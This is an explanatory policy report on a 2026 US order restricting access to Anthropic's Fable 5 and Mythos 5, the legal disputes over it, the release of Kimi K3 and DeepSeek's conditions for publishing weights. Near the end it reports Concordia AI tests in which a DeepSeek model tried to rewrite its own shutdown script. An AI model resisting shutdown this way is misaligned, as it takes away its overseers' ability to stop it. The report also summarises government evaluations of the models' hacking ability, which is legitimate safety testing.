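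Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for an explanation in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had tested the model, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it would need to do to have the restriction lifted. The original letter included instructions for applying for a licence but no end date.

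Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the United States has no clear public process for restricting a private company's model, and that a process created by executive action alone could disappear just as easily.

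### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence without first making a public rule. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to HSF Kramer (2026), Lutnick's letter was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to leading AI models.

He cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries.

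Lawyers found several parts of the order new. For example, Commerce treated the model itself as the controlled item, while its earlier rule had listed only weights. The EAR define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, such as the know-how for making a missile part. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 supplied that information.

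Another issue was the claim that using a hosted model is an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. For example, a French architect who runs a design program on an American server receives a drawing but not the program. Many companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

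The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, was also pending in Congress and had passed the House of Representatives in January. Critics saw the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have the power to control remote access. It is supporting evidence at most, because legislators sometimes grant a power explicitly to settle doubt about whether an agency already has it.

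Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might defend its position. Because competitors can train their own models on a hosted model's answers (distillation), Commerce could argue that access gradually transfers the technology. It could cite Anthropic's warnings about Chinese developers. But BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, even though engineers can, with time, reconstruct source code from it.

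The essay suggests that the exclusion for published software might give Anthropic a defence. That argument looks weak because Fable 5 was widely available only as a service, which gave the public the model's answers but not the model itself.

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have meant to control. Model weights fit export law best, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have mainly affected the company's foreign employees, perhaps including people it needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce could also argue that particular answers are controlled technology, for example if they help someone develop a cyberweapon covered by the EAR. To justify a ban on all access, which is how Anthropic read the order, Commerce would also have to argue that the safeguards could not be trusted to stop those answers. That was the factual point the two sides disputed.

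The order's reach was hard to reconcile with the power Lutnick had cited. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, but he used it to require a licence even for ordinary Canadian civilians. The argument about front companies explains why a control might extend beyond China, but it doesn't show that every foreigner is likely to be a front, and Americans can act as fronts too.

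The House members also asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have taken a more orderly approach by publishing the technical features that made a model a concern. It could have done this using the temporary category on its control list for items it has not yet classified. Other developers would then have known whether their own models were likely to need a licence.

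### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only legal challenge described in accounts of the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order and to suspend it while the case continued.

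Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), it argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many US sanctions, protects the exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films, and Legion claimed that this protection covered Fable 5. It also argued that no category on the control list applied to the use of a hosted model.

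In The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion calls the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential," arguing that a company that falls behind in AI can't catch up. This claim is difficult to accept in full because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. The legal objections did not depend on the claim, though a court would have wanted proof of irreparable harm before suspending the order.

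Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As a result, no court decided whether using a hosted model can be an export, and Commerce could send another company the same kind of letter. An order that lasts less than three weeks may always end before a judge can rule on it.

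### What sorting users by nationality would have taken

Anthropic would have had to determine whether each user was a US person, a group that includes green-card holders and refugees as well as citizens. It would also have had to determine each user's location, because Lutnick's letter covered exports to every destination.

If a student in Boston pays for Claude with an American bank card, Anthropic can see the card, an email address and an internet address, all of which suggest that the student is in the United States. They would look the same whether the student came from Lyon or Ohio. A driving licence would not show that the student was eligible either, since many foreigners hold one. The student would need to show a passport, a birth certificate with photo identification, a green card, or proof of asylum, and Anthropic would need to check that the document was genuine and belonged to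 the person presenting it. It would then have to check the student's location at each login, and software that disguises an internet address can defeat that check.

Ninety minutes was not enough time to check users' documents, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten million American users had uploaded documents that evening and software had approved 95% of them. Checking the other 500,000 by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken about 41,700 hours. Finishing within 90 minutes would have required nearly 28,000 trained reviewers.

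A company account is harder in some ways, because the customer and the user are different. Legion was an American company, so its own status was not a problem, but its developers in Canada were foreign persons outside the United States. Anthropic would have had to ask Legion which employees could lawfully use the model, give each of them a separate login, and trust Legion to stop them from sharing it. Legion would have had to check its contractors too. A company incorporated abroad is itself a foreign person, so even its American employees in Chicago might have needed a licence to use its account.

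The order is hardest to apply to automated systems. A program that calls a model identifies itself with a key, a long password that shows which customer should pay. Suppose an American software company uses Fable 5 to answer questions from visitors to its website. Questions from Denver and São Paulo would reach Anthropic with the same key. To comply, the company would have to establish each visitor's status and location, or send everyone it had not checked to a model the order does not cover.

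Some programs run without a user present. An automated agent might review a company's code overnight and leave its suggestions in a shared folder, where an Indian engineer reads them the next morning. It is unclear whether this counted as an export to the engineer, who never used the model, because Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not mention individual answers.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised customers to search their systems for every tool that might call the restricted models. Some products switch to the newest model automatically, and others reach it through another company's cloud service, so a business could have been using Fable 5 without anyone choosing it. The firm also recommended that customers record when access stopped and which model they used instead.

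### Employees and discrimination law

The employment rules described earlier would have applied to a company that sorted its staff this way. Asking staff who use a restricted model to prove their status is defensible if the employer keeps those documents separate from the ones it collects to confirm the right to work. Guessing status from names or accents would expose the employer to a claim of national origin discrimination.

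The easiest mistake would have been to limit the model to US citizens. Green-card holders and refugees needed no licence, so the order was no reason to exclude them. An employer that advertised a citizens-only programming job because the work involved Fable 5 could violate 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, the statute on discrimination in hiring and firing.

Section 1324b does not protect engineers on temporary visas against citizenship discrimination. An engineer who lost projects or a promotion because of losing access to the model might still have a claim under Section 1981, the civil rights statute on contracts. Anthropic could have defended itself by citing Lutnick's letter, which was addressed to it by name. A customer that moved its visa holders to worse work as a precaution would have had a weaker defense, because Lutnick had not written to the customer.

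The 26 June exemption solved this problem only for the listed organisations, whose foreign employees could use Mythos 5 on the same terms as their American colleagues.

### Why the shutdown worked

Within hours, Anthropic cut off a model it had offered to hundreds of millions of people. It could do this because every request to a hosted model has to reach the provider's computers, which serve as a chokepoint. R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a port where officials can check serial numbers. That is a good objection to controls on software that people can copy, but not to controls on hosted models.

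If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter three days later would have come too late to restrict access to them. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a hosted model, but it is almost no evidence on whether a nationality check reduces misuse, because Anthropic never built one. Officials said they needed time to strengthen government systems, but it is not publicly known how much they had repaired by the time Fable 5 returned.

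The ease of stopping access also harms customers who did nothing wrong. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed AI of its own. A hospital in Lyon that builds its records system on a hosted American model now has to plan for losing that model on a Friday night. It can avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on its own machines, and some of the most capable ones come from China.

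## Kimi K3 and the limits of a gate in one country

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model. Fortune (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. Moonshot also promised to publish the weights. The US government could make Anthropic withdraw a model but had no such power over Moonshot.

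Moonshot put K3's weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. According to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and users can modify it and run it on their own machines. Under the licence, a business that sells hosted access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months (Willison, 2026). Like Meta's clause on companies with 700 million users, this affects commercial rivals rather than criminals. Seven providers were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter.

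Moonshot had a practical reason to publish K3's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own chips. US chip controls may therefore encourage Chinese developers to publish weights, since a company that cannot get enough chips needs others to serve its users.

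### How close K3 came

K3 did best at ordinary commercial work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in tests by the evaluation company Arena, K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and it cost 40% less.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average. K3 never did, although its overall score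 of 32% beat the 24% of GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model at hacking.

The institutes also asked the models to break into a simulated company network, an attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, so the successful attempt shows only that K3 can attack small, poorly protected systems.

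These results overstate the American models' advantage for an attacker without vetted access. UK AISI and CAISI switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses the request.

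UK AISI also found that recent open models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In The Decoder's view, K3's results fit the newer range. CAISI estimated a slightly longer gap for general ability, placing DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier in an April 2026 test (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

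Neither institute appears to have published a newer estimate by early December. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3 and Anthropic has released Mythos 5.2, so the gap may have changed. Several months is still the most reasonable assumption, but the "four to seven" figure is not a December measurement.

### What a few months' lead is worth

A simple example shows why the gap matters so much. Suppose an American company's new model would help criminals carry out ten extra attacks a month, each costing the victims $1 million. A gate prevents 80% of these attacks, which saves $8 million a month, but its delays and refusals cost honest users $3 million a month. Once a foreign developer publishes an equally useful model, the gate no longer prevents any of the attacks.

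If the lead lasts L months and the company keeps the gate for T months, where T is at least L, the net benefit is 8L − 3T million dollars.

| Lead over the free model | Net benefit if the gate stays for 12 months | Net benefit if the gate ends with the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $60 million | $60 million |
| 6 months | $12 million | $30 million |
| 4 months | –$4 million | $20 million |
| None | –$36 million | Nothing |

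The amounts are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Once the lead ends, the gate has no further benefit but remains a burden until somebody removes it. A gate on American weights weaker than K3 would fall in the bottom row from the start.

A free model is rarely a perfect substitute, however. If it gave criminals 40% of the help that the gated model would, the gate could still prevent 80% of the other six attacks a month. That would save $4.8 million, more than the $3 million cost. The gate would stop being worthwhile only if the free model provided more than about 63% of the help. K3's poor results at writing exploits suggest that a gate around the best American hacking models still withheld something useful after 27 July, although a gate around their website-building skills would have withheld very little.

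A company that releases a better model every six months, each with a six-month lead, can keep criminals about half a year behind indefinitely, but they will still eventually reach every level of ability. If an open model becomes able to help design a dangerous virus, the gates on earlier models will have provided about six months to prepare.

Hundreds of foreign products undercut the encryption controls of the 1990s, but it takes only one published model to undercut a gate on weights.

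### Responses considered in Washington

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic had already accused the company of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

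Officials considered several ways to respond. BIS was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had obtained advanced American chips, and The Information reported that BIS could add Moonshot to the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Officials also reportedly might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and Lawfare mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting them.

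The Entity List restricts what a foreign company can receive from the United States. A designation would make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips, but an American bank that downloads K3 sends Moonshot nothing. SiliconANGLE says a designation would effectively stop American companies from using a laboratory's models without a licence, which probably overstates its direct effect. The bank might still avoid K3 out of caution, and it would need legal advice before sending Moonshot technical information or paying for support.

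In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. As of early December, the government does not appear to have listed or sanctioned Moonshot over K3, or banned Americans from using Chinese weights. The clearest action was the November rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, which might slow their next models but does not affect K3.

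### Why an import ban is different

An export control applies to whoever holds the item before it leaves the country. For example, the US government can order Anthropic not to send weights abroad. But K3 was already on computers around the world, so an American import ban would have to apply to the people receiving the model, and only to those the US government could enforce it against.

| Measure | Who has to obey | Who can still use K3 |
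|---|---|---|
| Export control on American weights | American developers | Everyone |
| Moonshot on the Entity List | Suppliers of US technology | Everyone with a copy |
| Ban on hosting K3 | US websites and cloud companies | People with their own machines or a foreign host |
| Ban on business use | US companies | Criminals, foreigners and probably private individuals |

An import ban could still serve other purposes, such as keeping a model with hidden flaws out of American hospitals or denying customers to a Chinese company. But it would do very little to keep K3 from a hacker in another country.

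In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examined what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. One difficulty is deciding what counts as K3. Users can compress the weights, fine-tune them, or use K3's answers to train another model. If a start-up in Texas fine-tunes K3 to read invoices and sells the result under a new name, its customers may not know where the model came from. A ban that covered only the original file would be easy to avoid, while one that covered every model derived from it would require companies to trace the origins of each model they use. A ban on downloading or publishing weights would also raise unsettled First Amendment questions.

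Tech Policy Press argues that a ban on dangerous open models would work better than critics expect, because bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This is a fair point about a model as large as K3. At four bits per weight, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which few criminals own. But they could rent that many for $36 an hour, at an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, and companies outside the United States also rent out chips. The ban would hinder a casual American criminal more than a foreign gang, and it would be less effective against smaller models that run on one machine.

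Khawam argued in September that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Such chokepoints exist for chips, hosted models and unpublished weights, but not for published weights. Hosting companies still provide a partial chokepoint for the largest models, because running them takes so much computing power. Similarly, according to Just Security, export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

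Controlling the export of American open-weight models would be even worse, according to another Just Security article. Developers would have to check every recipient's identity, which would end open access, and foreign users could turn to other suppliers. The controls would largely not affect Americans who wanted to misuse a model at home.

### The industry letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they argue that start-ups and universities can build on open weights without training their own models, that competition lowers prices, and that customers keep control of their data and cannot be locked into one provider.

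They also argue on safety grounds that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that they might never see in a closed one. They add that if society relies on a few closed models, a failure or break-in at one company could affect many people. The signers accept that a developer loses control of published weights, but they want protections based on demonstrated harms.

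The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack, which is some evidence for the claim about defenders. The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker. Volunteers who find a flaw in a program can read the faulty line, correct it and send everyone an update, but researchers who find that a model will help make a poison usually cannot identify the weights responsible.

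Waiting for demonstrated harm is also a poor rule when the harm could be severe. It may be reasonable for spam, which people can filter once they see it, but if somebody uses a model in a biological attack, the developer can't withdraw weights it has already released.

ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories to the letter within days, including OpenAI and Google, and by September there were more than 230. Many had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and cloud companies can charge for hosting one. OpenAI's support was qualified. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a spokesperson said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness but called for a national framework to test new models quickly.

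### Anthropic's alternative to a ban

Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated banning open models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good".

In the statement, published by Anthropic, Amodei argues that banning American companies from using Chinese weights would address neither of the two threats he names. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will use superior AI to dominate other countries or repress its own people. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to the army, so it matters little whether it also publishes other models. His second fear is that individuals will use AI for cyberattacks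 or biological weapons, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. Open weights make misuse harder to prevent, but legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

Amodei proposes three other measures: keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the best American models, but not past them. If he is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead, and the value of any American gate depends on that lead.

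He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wants such questions settled by testing rather than assumption. This is a better argument than a general warning about open weights, because the balance between attack and defence probably differs by field, and a software company can repair a flaw much faster than a country can vaccinate its population.

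Mandatory testing has the same geographical limit as the other American measures. Congress could require Anthropic to test a model before release, but it could not require Moonshot to do so before posting one in Beijing. Amodei acknowledges that effective testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would also suffer from an attack. He does not say what should happen to a model that fails. If the developer could still publish it, the test would provide information about the model but do little to protect anyone.

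Anthropic has a commercial interest in all three measures because they would burden its Chinese competitors. Its opposition to a ban is more credible, since a ban, as Amodei concedes, would have protected American AI companies from competition.

### People and countries outside the gate

An identity check can be dangerous for someone threatened by their own government. Suppose a journalist under an authoritarian government wants to search thousands of leaked documents for evidence of corruption. To use a gated service, the journalist would have to send a passport to a foreign company and enter sensitive questions into a system that keeps records. The service might also refuse customers from that country. With a small open-weight model on a laptop, the journalist can work offline and leave no record with a provider.

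K3 is far too large for this, and Chinese models may avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, although users can sometimes undo this with fine-tuning. The case therefore best supports keeping modest models ungated. It supports publishing a model that could help design a virus much less, because the journalist does not need that ability. The secret police can use the same open models, but they have other options, which the journalist may lack.

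Governments are also concerned about sovereignty, or control over the technology their countries rely on. After the June shutdown, a ministry might run K3 on its own servers so that neither Washington nor Beijing could switch it off. Axios also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who fears that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research.

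Downloaded weights reduce a country's dependence on others, but it still needs chips, many of which fall under US export rules, and newer models as its current ones become outdated. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the ministry would keep K3 but gradually fall behind. Lawfare argues that the debate has focused on weapons, hacking, censorship and data flowing to Beijing, and that these risks are real but not the largest.

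China might also restrict the supply of open-weight models. Uren reported on 24 July that it was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology that would cover them. Moonshot published K3 three days later and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, so no general ban was in force then, and none appears to have taken effect by early December.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

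On 3 December, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that could stop it from releasing its most capable models openly. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that hosted access and open weights need separate approvals. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model without publishing its weights.

The company assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分"门槛"* (Zhao, 2026), the company rates a model separately for each risk and ignores the model's place in general rankings. A model that is mediocre at mathematics but excellent at hacking would still get a high risk rating for cyberattacks. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) gives the conditions for each level.

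| Level | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Comparison with fixed "red lines", safeguards that preferably survive release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
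| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis shows an adequate, documented margin below the red lines; the committee must also approve |

When DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it tests the model without the filters used on its hosted service, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. In tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

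This gate is based on what the model can do, regardless of who wants it. Once DeepSeek publishes the weights, a student in Lagos has the same access as a laboratory in Beijing. The gate requires no identity checks, so nobody can get past it by faking an identity. But DeepSeek also has no obvious way to give a trusted biologist weights that they need but that are too dangerous for everyone else, unless it adds vetted access during a staged release.

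A model's level depends partly on other companies' models. A DeepSeek model that scored 60 on a hacking test would fall in L3 if the best open model scored 50 and the best closed one 58. If an American company then released a closed model that scored 80, the DeepSeek model would drop to L2, although it would be just as useful to a criminal as before. The red lines are meant to catch this problem, since DeepSeek has to compare both L2 and L3 models with them. DeepSeek also records each model's cumulative contribution to risk, which could help it notice when many small steps add up.

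Outsiders may find it hard to check the result because DeepSeek documents the safety margin internally and the ethics committee consists of at least seven people from the company's teams, though it can invite outside experts. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from the company's website by 4 December, so it is unclear whether the published version is final.

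Guancha also reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. If the leading Chinese developers all held back their most dangerous weights, closed models would keep their lead longer, and gates on access to them would be more useful. But if one developer published anyway, everyone the others had refused could use its model.
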